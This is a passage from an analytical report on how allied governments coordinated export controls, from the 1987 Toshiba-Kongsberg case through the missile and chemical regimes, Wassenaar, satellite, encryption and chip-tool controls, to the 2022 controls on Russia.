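The panel also found that CoCom members enforced the list unevenly, and a serious failure of enforcement became public in March 1987. The Soviet navy wanted quieter propellers to make its submarines harder to detect. Cutting them required a milling machine that could move its tool along many axes at once. CoCom banned selling the Soviet bloc milling machines with more than two axes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviets four machines with nine axes for about $17 million, and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computer equipment to control them.

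Both companies lied to their governments. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* recounts that the Japanese trade ministry was told the machines were a simpler model, within CoCom's limits, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg's representative said its controllers would run less sophisticated machinery. Two of the machines were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983.

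Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno report that the company agreed to sell after learning that French firms had sold the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government defended that sale by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the limits and that CoCom did not work very well. Although every member had agreed to the ban, one country's breach gave a firm in another a reason to break it too.

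Norway admitted the violation early in 1987. Japan did so by July after several months of foot-dragging, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. By then the House and Senate had voted for different versions of sanctions on the companies. By September Japan had raised its criminal penalties, tightened licensing, and required companies to set up their own export checks under government monitoring, and Norway was about to introduce a comprehensive new export control law, according to the Reagan Library (1987). In March 1988 a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. Later that year Congress required the president to bar the company's products from the United States for three years. The law exempted contracts signed before 30 June 1987, according to a customs ruling in TariffLens' *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception*.

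Japan and Norway changed their rules before any American import ban took effect. The votes in Congress probably hurried them, since threats of sanctions often have more effect than the sanctions themselves. But neither government defended the sale, and both had recognised that their penalties were too weak, according to American officials' talking points released by the CIA (1987).

### Keeping a promise and accepting a rule

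In both cases Washington threatened foreign companies with the loss of American business. The companies' governments protected them in 1982 but tightened the law against them in 1987, largely because of what the governments had already agreed to. Japan and Norway had accepted CoCom's limits on milling machines and written them into their own export rules, so American pressure reinforced national law. No European government had agreed to stop selling compressors, so a French firm that obeyed Washington in 1982 would have disobeyed its own government.

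The earlier promise also meant that Washington had less to ask for. A government that agrees to a control list accepts in advance that its firms will lose some sales, so in 1987 the United States had only to ask for better enforcement of existing rules. In 1982 it had asked governments in a recession to give up large orders, including signed contracts, without any earlier agreement to do so. Lind and Mastanduno link America's extraterritorial sanctions on its allies to frustration with weak enforcement. That explanation fits the Toshiba case better than the pipeline, because CoCom had no pipeline rule to enforce.

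Other differences made the Toshiba case easier. The sale was worth $17 million, while European industry hoped for some $10–15 billion in Soviet pipeline orders. Quieter Soviet submarines threatened Japan and Norway as well as the United States, whereas the allies disagreed over whether Soviet gas threatened anyone. Norway and Japan also had little to gain by defending companies that had deceived them. Two cases cannot show how much each difference mattered.

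The agreement also did not expose the violation. The first machines had been in the Leningrad shipyard for more than three years when the sale became public.

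## Chemical and missile controls, 1983–1993

On 30 November 1982, seventeen days after he lifted the pipeline ban, President Reagan signed a directive instructing officials to work out controls on nuclear-capable missiles jointly with the other countries that supplied the technology. The United States spent the next four years negotiating a common list with six allies. For the ingredients of chemical weapons, several governments first wrote separate rules in 1984, then met the following year to align them.

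### Gaps between national rules

Chemical weapons are made from precursors, chemicals that may also have legitimate industrial uses. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had obtained at least some of its precursors through ordinary trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. In April several governments began requiring export licences for certain chemicals, partly to ensure that their own industries were not helping to produce such weapons.

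The national rules differed in coverage and in how officials applied them, and people were soon trying to get round them. A buyer who needed a licence in one country could look for another where the same chemical needed none. This resembled backfilling, although no government had set out to take another's sales. In April 1985 Australia proposed a meeting of the countries with controls. Fifteen of them and the European Commission met in Brussels that June, and the meetings became the Australia Group.

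According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, members refuse a licence only if they have particular concern that the goods will be used for weapons. Most legitimate trade therefore continues, and π, the profit a member gives up, is small.

The chemical controls count as acting first, because the first rules took effect before the suppliers had agreed on anything. But Australia only had to persuade governments that already had controls to align them, and no single government was asking reluctant partners to follow it.

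### Seven governments and one missile list

American concern about missiles grew in the late 1970s. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979. Such programmes depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. The United States had restricted exports of space-launch technology since 1972 and tightened its missile controls in 1982, so it already had its own rules when it entered the talks.

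American officials approached Britain first, then France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan. The seven countries first met together in June 1983 (Ozga 1994, *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*). The hardest question was whether to control space rockets. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile, but controlling it would restrict civilian goods and could damage joint space projects. The United States needed about 18 months to win over all six allies on this point (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*).

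The seven governments reached a consensus in March 1985 and agreed to apply the controls before announcing them. France then delayed the announcement to seek American concessions on an unrelated nuclear treaty. On 16 April 1987 the governments exchanged diplomatic notes and published the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

The guidelines sort goods into two categories:

- Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages and engines. Governments apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these items and do not export the factories that make them at all.
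- Category II covers parts and materials with other uses, such as propellants, navigation instruments and test equipment. Governments judge these sales case by case.

The lightest nuclear warhead that a new nuclear state could be expected to build weighed roughly 500 kilograms. In the most compact regions where such a state might use one, chiefly the Middle East, opponents were 300 kilometres apart.

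Ozga reports that the regime's rules were "virtually identical" to earlier American ones, so four years of talks had brought the allies close to Washington's position. But the Americans also compromised on some points, as Speier, a Pentagon official, describes in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). Because the seven governments adopted a common list, none could easily profit from another's restraint.

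### Leaks in Western Europe

The agreement covered most of the important Western suppliers, but their governments enforced it poorly. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that West European firms were helping Argentina to build the Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. American intelligence concluded in 1988 that Argentina meant to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

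One supplier was the Italian company SNIA-BPD. Washington cut off its access to American technology until Italy responded to the complaints in April 1988. Italian prosecutors later charged nine former employees, but they were cleared in November 1992 because Italy had joined the regime without a law to punish violations and did not pass one until 1990.

Members also disagreed about what the guidelines allowed. In 1989 France planned to transfer its Viking rocket engine technology to Brazil. French officials said the guidelines permitted this if Brazil gave adequate assurances of peaceful use, while British officials accused France of reading them loosely. The Bush administration persuaded France not to go ahead. Washington weakened its own case in 1990 by returning seven rocket casings to Brazil after heat treatment in the United States. The Pentagon considered this a clear violation of American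 policy, but the State Department did not.

### The American law of 1990

In November 1990 Congress required the president to punish foreign companies for trade that breached the guidelines. The Bush administration opposed the measure because it wanted to weigh missile sales against other interests. Senator Richard Lugar asked whether allies would still share information about their own companies if doing so could lead to American sanctions.

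The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* depend on the category of the goods. For Category II items, a company loses missile-related American government contracts and export licences for two years. For Category I items, it loses all American government contracts and all licences for military goods for at least two years. If its sale contributed substantially to a missile programme outside the regime, the president must also ban imports of its products. He can waive the penalties if he finds a waiver essential to national security.

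Congress avoided the kind of conflict with allied governments that the pipeline ban had caused. The law exempts sales that a government adhering to the regime has lawfully authorised, and it does not penalise a company whose own government takes adequate action against it. An ally could therefore protect its firms from US penalties by policing them itself. Countries outside the regime had no such protection, which gave them a reason to join.

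Israel had been working on missiles with South Africa and risked losing American defence business. In October 1991 it quickly promised to follow the guidelines. Washington waived the sanctions against Israel but imposed them on South Africa's state arms company. In 1993 South Africa abandoned its space rocket, which its government had also judged uneconomic. The law had little effect on North Korea, which was already under a comprehensive embargo and earned much of its foreign currency from missile sales. Washington sanctioned North Korean exporters twice in 1992, but they kept selling.

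### Missile parts for Pakistan

China had little reason to accept rules it had not helped write. In 1987 it sold Saudi Arabia an estimated 36 intermediate-range missiles for about $3–3.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It then developed the M-11, a shorter-range missile, for export. China said the M-11 could carry 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres and so fell below the limit. American officials replied that with a lighter, 500-kilogram warhead it would fly more than 300 kilometres.

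In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan. It also blocked sales of fast computers and of satellites that China was to launch. China then agreed to observe the guidelines if Washington lifted the sanctions, and confirmed this in a letter in February 1992. Washington waived the sanctions in March.

By December newspapers reported that American analysts had seen about two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned 11 Chinese entities and Pakistan's defence ministry, though it formally accused China only of shipping related equipment. American satellite makers wanted the penalties weakened, and within days officials offered to negotiate a waiver. In October 1994 China promised in a public joint statement not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of exceeding the regime's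 limits. It had accepted the American interpretation of the M-11, and the United States lifted the sanctions again.

These promises held only in part. The 1996 report noted that Washington had not formally found that China had sold any complete missiles since the Saudi deal, and a feared sale of longer-range missiles to Syria apparently did not go ahead. But according to some reported intelligence findings, more than 30 complete M-11s had reached Pakistan. In 1996 it emerged that China was helping Pakistan build a factory for the missile. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002) still listed missile plants in Pakistan among the American concerns and recorded further sanctions.

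China also complained that the United States was inconsistent. After the United States decided in September 1992 to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, China threatened to withdraw its missile pledge.

### Rocket engines for India

The Soviet Union agreed in June 1990 to observe the guidelines. Soon afterwards its space industry signed a contract worth about $350 million to supply India with cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled liquid fuel, and the technology to make them. India said it wanted to launch satellites. Indian and Russian officials argued at the time that such engines were unsuitable for missiles and that the sale fell outside the rules. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, repeats this argument.

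On 11 May 1992 Washington imposed two-year bans on trade with the Russian seller, Glavkosmos, and the Indian Space Research Organisation, but the sanctions alone did not stop the contract. According to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), all the regime's members had found the contract inconsistent with the guidelines.

The Clinton administration added a reward. In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines without the know-how and to adopt the regime's export rules. In return it would get talks on space cooperation and a chance to launch American satellites, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) reported. Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian space agency, valued American goodwill at about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's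 selfish volte face* (1993). In the earlier model's terms, p exceeded π, so Russia would have gained by agreeing even if it saw no danger in the sale.

Prior agreement among the allies, which the pipeline ban had lacked, also helped. France had offered India the same kind of engine technology in 1989, but in July 1992, under American pressure, it said it would supply no rocket technology unless India joined the regime. India therefore could not simply turn to France when Russia backed out.

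Russia supplied seven engines, as the bargain required, and for years India's heaviest rockets could not fly without them, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*. But Bowen cites reports that Russia continued to transfer technology during 1993, until it had completed 60 to 80 percent of what it had promised in the contract. India sped up work on its own engine.

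### Two groups on five measures

Both groups have lasted about four decades and gained members. The Australia Group now has 42 countries and the European Union, according to Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*. The missile regime had 25 members by the end of 1993 and has 35 today, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Thirteen members joined between August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and June 1993. Many gave up little by joining. Ireland, for example, made none of the most sensitive items and joined mainly so that traders could not use the country as a transit point.

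Both groups updated their lists. The Australia Group began work on biological weapons in 1990, and its chemical list eventually reached 54 precursors. The missile regime was slower at first. Its technical list dated from the mid-1980s, and when members compared their national versions, they found they were not controlling the same items. They revised the list in 1991 and extended the guidelines in January 1993 to missiles meant for chemical or biological weapons. But they would not lower the range limit, and in 1992 they declined to add to the guidelines an American rule covering unlisted goods bound for suspect projects.

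Enforcement is harder to compare. In the missile regime's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 export licences and the other members together reported refusing 13, although some of the gap may reflect differences in the number of applications. The Australia Group says it cannot measure its effect exactly, but believes its controls raised the cost of chemical weapons and forced some buyers to use less efficient ways of making them.

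Australia still chairs the group it started. The United States has been less consistent on missiles. From 1993 it let new members keep civilian rocket programmes and considered selling them space technology, which critics in Congress feared would spread missiles. In July 2020 it loosened its policy on exporting some large drones that the guidelines cover. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, defended the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*.

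### Small markets and shared fears

Both groups may have been easy to form because the trade was small and everyone feared the weapons. An American official partly conceded the first point in 1987, when he said there was "no feasible way" to control aircraft as strictly as missiles because the world traded tens of billions of dollars' worth of aircraft each year. A Chinese vice foreign minister later called this a double standard, since fighters can also carry nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Western governments had restricted the missiles that China exported but left out the aircraft that their own firms sold in much larger numbers.

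The objection is strong for the Australia Group. Iraq's use of gas had alarmed its members, and their controls affected only a small part of the chemical trade. The members would probably have agreed on similar rules if they had met in 1984 before imposing any. Their success is therefore weak evidence of whether acting first works in a market where exporters stand to lose major sales.

The argument is weaker for missiles. Bowen attributes the regime's early troubles to a lack of consensus about how serious the threat was, and France wanted to sell the engines that Washington most wanted to control. Sellers outside the group also made large sums. China earned several times as much from the Saudi sale alone as General Electric and Caterpillar lost over the Soviet pipeline.

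## Satellites, encryption and early chip tools, 1994–2014

The 17 governments in CoCom agreed to close it in November 1993, while the missile and chemical groups were still gaining members. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, they no longer thought an East-West division was the right basis for export controls. The Clinton administration wanted a successor that would admit some of the countries CoCom had restricted, and hoped to have it ready when CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. No agreement was reached by then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. Since January 1994, each government had been deciding for itself what its firms could export, and none could veto another's decision.

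Negotiators needed five rounds of talks over two years at Wassenaar, a town outside The Hague, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement* by Davis (1996), an American under secretary of state. In December 1995, 28 governments agreed to the new regime. They adopted its founding document on 12 July 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997), and Russia was among the early members.

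Wassenaar members need consensus to change the common list, but they have no say over one another's sales. Under CoCom, a government that wanted an exception for one of its firms had to ask the others, and any of them could refuse. Wassenaar members made looser promises, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the congressional auditors. They would control exports of listed goods, refrain from sales they judged would add to instability or the spread of weapons, and tell each other about some of their approvals and refusals. They did not have to report exports at all for 97 percent of the listed electronics. The arrangement has no "no undercut" rule, under which members would not sell what another member had recently refused to sell. One of its officials told GAO that only such a rule could relieve the competitive pressure to approve exports.

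Members also disagreed over which buyers to worry about. They had an informal understanding that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea needed special care, but the Russian representative told GAO that his government considered Iran a "normal country". In *The Return of Export Controls*, the trade economist Bown (2023) blames the regime's weakness on Russia's membership, the need for unanimity and the limited aims of its founders. Russia's membership and the unanimity rule became much greater handicaps after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

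The governments had consulted at length before the regime began, and they could agree on a wide membership because each gave up little. Washington wanted stricter limits on satellites, encryption and chipmaking tools than most of the others did, but it could generally impose them only on its own firms.

### Satellites on the munitions list

According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), the United States has usually treated commercial satellites as weapons since 1976, and few other countries have done the same. The State Department's rules for military goods, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), restrict technical exchanges with foreign customers as well as sales. In 1996 the government moved satellite controls to the Commerce Department, which regulates dual-use goods on easier terms.

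That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed. An insurance broker would not cover further launches without a report on the cause, and the American companies Loral and Hughes joined the inquiry. No American official took part. Members of Congress feared that the companies had helped China to improve its ballistic missiles. Loral and Hughes paid heavy fines, and in 1998 Congress voted to put satellites back on the munitions list with effect from 1999. Hoffner points out that most of the violations concerned the rocket, which the satellite licence had not covered.

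European governments let their own satellite makers sell to China. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts covered by those rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. The Space Review reported that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to American export rules since the change and had turned to European makers.

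The rule also lost American firms business in countries that Congress did not want to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) surveyed 3,780 organisations, and 257 said American controls had led foreign firms to avoid American space products or design them out. One small company reported that foreign contractors had asked it to leave ITAR equipment out of its bids. A larger company turned down a Canadian firm's order for magnets because it could not tell whether the rules applied. Another respondent said European customers had asked local suppliers to design equivalents of its products, which the suppliers then also sold in the United States.

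In the earlier model, b, the profit from backfilling, was fixed. For satellite parts it could grow over time, because the American rule gave foreign firms a reason to learn to make parts they had previously bought.

### How much of the decline the rule explains

The bureau put the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue at 63 percent in 1996–98 and 41 percent in 2002–05. For commercial satellites, The Space Review reported a fall in the American share from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent. An industry study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found that the American share dropped by 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45 percent. The study attributed most of Californian firms' losses that year to stiffer export controls.

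The dates do not fit this explanation well. Hoffner explains that the industry's statistics record revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 2000 by about 1997, before Congress acted. If the industry study counted revenue this way, the new rule can have caused little of the fall in 2000. The bureau's starting point of 1996–98 has a similar flaw, because revenue in those years came largely from orders placed in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the munitions list.

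Demand was also falling. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported that world revenue from satellite manufacturing had dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. It said the controls were hurting American firms, but that it might be impossible to tell how much of the lost share they explained. A smaller world market would lower the American share only if American makers lost proportionally more than others. They might have, according to Hoffner, because the collapse of the telecommunications boom bankrupted American operators, including Iridium, which had launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999.

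The American share then recovered while the rule was still in force, reaching 69 percent in 2013. Firms still reported lost sales, and estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion between 2003 and 2006. That was about 17 percent of American foreign sales of space goods, but only about 1 percent of the industry's total revenue. For 2009–12 the bureau's respondents put the loss at between $988 million and $2 billion, or roughly $250–500 million a year. All these estimates came from firms that wanted looser rules, so they are probably high. The rule closed the Chinese market to American makers and lost them some orders elsewhere, but it probably explains less than half of the fall in market share.

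The European satellites were also less independent of American suppliers than advertised. The State Department found that the most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained American parts. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had shipped parts without a licence and later paid fines. Some of the backfilling therefore depended on American firms breaking American export rules. It had almost stopped before Congress changed the law, and Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had scrapped its ITAR-free line by 2013.

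Even so, advocates of reform often cited the ITAR-free satellite. The Obama administration began a review of export controls in 2009, with strong support from the defence secretary, Robert Gates. In its defence act for the 2013 fiscal year, Congress allowed satellites to return to the Commerce Department's list but insisted on keeping the ban on exports to China. The change took effect in November 2014. Kevin Wolf, then an assistant secretary of commerce, said that the ban covered any American content in a foreign-made satellite, "regardless of significance".

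Hoffner thinks the China ban made the reform acceptable to Congress. He adds that military space budgets were shrinking, so the government had more reason to help satellite firms find commercial customers. After fifteen years, the United States eased the controls that obstructed trade with its allies and kept the ones aimed at China.

### Encryption and the two-year limit

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, and the American government used key length to decide which products firms could easily export. In 1992 it agreed to quickly approve certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key has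 about 65,000 times as many possibilities, so breaking one would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years.

Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules. They argue that the export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer firms typically made more than half their sales abroad, and building a separate version with stronger encryption for the home market was expensive. Many therefore sold the weaker version to everyone.

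Police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading the messages they intercepted. In early 1993 the U.S. government moved to replace the existing 56-bit encryption standard with an 80-bit one that had a built-in way for officials to decode messages. It later adopted the new standard, but few people used it. American officials also promoted key recovery, which would give the authorities access to a deposited copy of a user's key. The Wassenaar list did not cover mass-market encryption software, so foreign firms could export strong products that American firms could not. Washington therefore needed other governments' help, and David Aaron, President Clinton's special envoy for cryptology, led the effort to get it.

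In December 1998 the 33 Wassenaar members reached a compromise in Vienna that freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits and, for the first time, controlled mass-market software with keys above 64 bits. USIS's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), a US government press release, said this closed "a significant loophole" after two years of American work. Five days later the German economics ministry said that the members had relaxed the controls and that attempts to give key recovery products special treatment had failed. Kuner (1998), a lawyer in Brussels, translated the ministry's statement under the title *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*.

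The German ministry also noted that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless the members agreed to renew it. Under the consensus rule, a single objection could usually keep a control in place, but the expiry date meant that a single objection to renewal would end this one.

In September 1999 the United States announced a new encryption policy, and in January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect. American firms could sell encryption of any key length to individuals and companies almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one, and sales to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. American companies had worried that the European Union might let its own firms export encryption freely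 within Europe and to some other countries. The bureau promised to keep American exporters from being at a disadvantage if it did.

Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit at their meeting of 30 November and 1 December 2000, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*. Washington had worked for two years to obtain the limit, which lasted two years, and had freed most of its own exports after the first thirteen months.

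Backfilling is hard to measure in this case. Diffie and Landau write that computer firms in Europe and Asia were eager to challenge American ones, but they give no figures for lost sales. Software also spread abroad despite the controls, without any foreign seller. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a program called Pretty Good Privacy with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for over a year and dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. No agreement among suppliers could have stopped that code from leaving the country.

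### Chipmaking tools for China

American officials also tried to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. Senior officials told GAO in 2001 that their practice was to keep Chinese factories at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the leading edge. Each generation shrinks the smallest features on a chip, for example from 0.25 to 0.18 microns. The Commerce, Defense and State departments disputed that this was ever policy, but in the same comments Commerce acknowledged applying the limit to certain exports.

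GAO found that the practice was not working. Chinese chipmaking was seven to ten years behind American chipmaking in 1986 but two years or less behind by 2002. The United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of chip tools. European, Japanese and American authorities all licensed equipment at least two generations more advanced than the threshold on the common list.

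The clearest case of backfilling began in May 1998, when the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a machine to a semiconductor institute in Hebei. The machine deposits thin layers of material for chips that can go into missiles and satellites. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute an equivalent one. The United States protested to the German government, but Germany had broken no Wassenaar rule and could point out that the United States had licensed similar equipment to other Chinese buyers.

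A second American firm, ETEC, lost a sale in 2001 because its licence took too long. The customer, the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC, bought from Micronic of Sweden instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC. Industry members gave GAO six examples of sales lost to foreign competitors after licence refusals, but GAO could verify only these two.

American licensing was not very strict in any case. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, officials refused only 0.4 percent of equipment applications by value. Many licences set conditions on how buyers could use the machines, but American officials in China had not checked any of these machines in five years, partly because the Chinese government decided when they could visit. The United States had asked its allies to give up sales that it mostly allowed its own companies to make, and it could not show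 that its conditions were having any effect.

A joint control could have had considerable force because China relied on foreign equipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reported that foreign suppliers still provided nearly 97 percent, by value, of the chipmaking equipment China bought in 2006. China could not make its own lithography machines, which are among the most important in a chip factory. The United States could not make leading-edge ones either after a Dutch company bought the last competitive American maker in 2001. Japanese and Dutch firms led the field, so a control on American exporters alone would not have covered these machines.

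In June 2007 the US Commerce Department loosened its rules by starting a programme that let selected Chinese companies receive some controlled goods, including chip tools, without individual licences. It also drew up a rule on sales for military use in China, but cut the list of goods covered from 47 to 31, partly because Chinese buyers could get some of them from other countries. The Government Accountability Office wanted the department to suspend the licence-free programme until China agreed to inspections designed for it, but the department disagreed. The main American controls on chip tools stayed in place, though officials approved most sales. The United States did not impose much broader controls until 2022.

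### Small losses and strong lobbies

Firms in all three industries complained that controls sent business to foreign rivals, but the documented losses were mostly small. Over four years, American officials refused to license less than $8 million worth of chip tools and materials. Companies were more worried about future sales. In 2001 Applied Materials, the largest maker of chip tools, earned about 2 percent of its revenue from factories in China, and it expected 20 percent over the following decade. A company in that position had good reason to lobby against even a small control, because it could later be expanded.

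The ban on satellite exports to China survived this pressure, partly because the 2014 reform gave exporters easier access to most other customers. It also applied to American parts in European satellites.

Consulting other suppliers first would probably not have made these controls last much longer. Those suppliers put a low value on the security they would gain by joining (s in the earlier model) because few of them saw China as a threat. The lists they agreed on were also getting shorter. Of the changes Wassenaar members made to controls on chip equipment and materials between 1997 and 2000, half loosened controls and a third added new ones. The limit on mass-market encryption was the shortest-lived of all, even though Washington had persuaded the other members to adopt it.

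## Controls on Russia and lists agreed among allies, 2022–2025

In early 2022, the suppliers that had shown little interest in American limits on chip tools for China agreed within weeks to stop selling Russia most advanced technology. They settled the main terms before any of them imposed the new controls, which makes this the best modern example of consulting first.

### Talks before the invasion

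The United States and the European Union laid some of the groundwork before the crisis, launching a Trade and Technology Council with a working group on export controls in September 2021. In *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) recalled companies telling both sides that October that they disliked American rules that reached into Europe, because such rules made European firms wary of working with American ones.

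Talks about Russia intensified in late January 2022. The US Commerce Department held more than 50 discussions with other governments before the invasion of 24 February, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Casts a Global Net to Stop Shipments to Russia* (2022). In mid-February Matthew Borman, an official with three decades in the department, flew to Brussels with an aerospace engineer to go through technical lists with the European Commission, which had to consult 27 member states. The Europeans wanted Russia to continue receiving nuclear reactor parts for safety reasons, and at least one country wanted to keep selling it cars.

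Boak (2022) reported in *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine, you’re not going* that European governments hesitated because their firms stood to lose several billion dollars a year. The title comes from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who warned reluctant counterparts that they would not want to be holdouts once people were dying. All of them agreed before the invasion.

Washington did not consult its allies on everything. Two officials told Boak that it held back its plan to freeze the Russian central bank's foreign assets in case Russia moved the money first. Washington proposed the freeze after the bombing began, and the Europeans agreed almost at once.

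Russia stockpiled some goods before the export controls took effect. Its imports of the most sensitive circuits from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a KSE Institute study by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026). But this increase came before the intensive talks among allies, and Russia could have anticipated controls because it knew its own plans. Washington had also publicly threatened sanctions in the hope of preventing an attack, so it could not have kept the controls secret.

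### An exemption for governments that matched the rule

The American rule took effect on the day of the invasion, and part of it covered goods made abroad. If a Malaysian factory made a controlled chip with American equipment and knew the chip was going to Russia, it needed an American licence, which officials would normally refuse. A stricter version covered almost anything made with American technology for listed Russian military buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) estimated that the rule on foreign-made goods for Russia as a whole would bring 2,000 extra licence applications a year, compared with 350 from the new controls on listed American goods.

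Countries that committed to "substantially similar" controls were exempt from the part of the American controls that applied abroad. The first exemption list had 32 countries: the 27 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Some had not yet put their commitments into law. Borman told The New York Times that the exemption "was really the key piece", because allies had long objected to American rules that bound their firms.

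In 1982 Washington had claimed comparable authority over European compressors for the Soviet pipeline, and European governments ordered their firms to ignore it. In 2022 a European firm that made goods with American technology answered to its own government, as long as that government had its own rule. The exemption was an inducement (p in the earlier model), and Washington gave up little by offering it. For countries that stayed out, the foreign rule still applied and reduced what their firms could earn by backfilling. Another benefit, according to CNAS (2022), was that allies would enforce the controls themselves, so Washington would not have to police foreign firms alone.

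The first American rule was less sweeping than it looked. It left out many goods, including mobile phones and some aircraft parts (Freifeld, 2022, *Exceptions to U.S. curbs on Russia seen weakening impact*).

### Did the members hold?

The coalition grew after the invasion. South Korea joined the exemption list in March 2022, followed by Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April and Taiwan in February 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) still lists all 38 countries.

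The United States could have done little alone. Kendler put the US share of Russia's imports at about 5 percent and the coalition's at roughly half. By the end of 2022 the coalition included 15 of Russia's 20 largest suppliers, according to Bromley's *The role and impact of multilateral trade restrictions on Russia and Belarus*. The other five were China, Turkey, Belarus, India and Brazil.

Members also kept updating the controls. The EU adopted nine packages of sanctions in 2022. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a common list of priority goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The list now has 50 types of goods, each identified by the customs code that exporters and shippers everywhere already use. In February 2024 they added computer-controlled machine tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024). Enforcement officials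 shared information through a G7 group. By February 2024, Washington had blacklisted more than 200 companies in third countries for passing goods to Russia.

Members' direct exports of the priority goods to Russia have almost disappeared. Most of the members that were slow to stop fell into two groups. South Korea and Taiwan reported appreciable sales until early 2023, although some of those goods may not yet have been under control. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden had relied most on the Russian market, and Risinger and colleagues found that they were generally among the slowest to cut ties. The governments of Poland and the Baltic states were also among those that most wanted to punish Russia, so their firms' slowness is weak evidence about official policy.

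The clearest weakening came in 2025, when Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated because American policy changed, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. None of the sources records a member government leaving the coalition to take over the other members' sales.

### Leakage through outsiders

Some goods still reached Russia through its neighbours. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* traces a surge of exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus, mainly from Germany and Italy, that was far too large for local demand to explain. The sums were tiny for both exporters, so stopping the trade would have cost them little.

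*Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way around the sanctions. A European exporter declares a shipment for Kyrgyzstan, but the goods enter Russia on the way and never leave. This accounted for around half of the abnormal exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Together with resale through those countries, it offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' overall impact, but more than half for many individual products.

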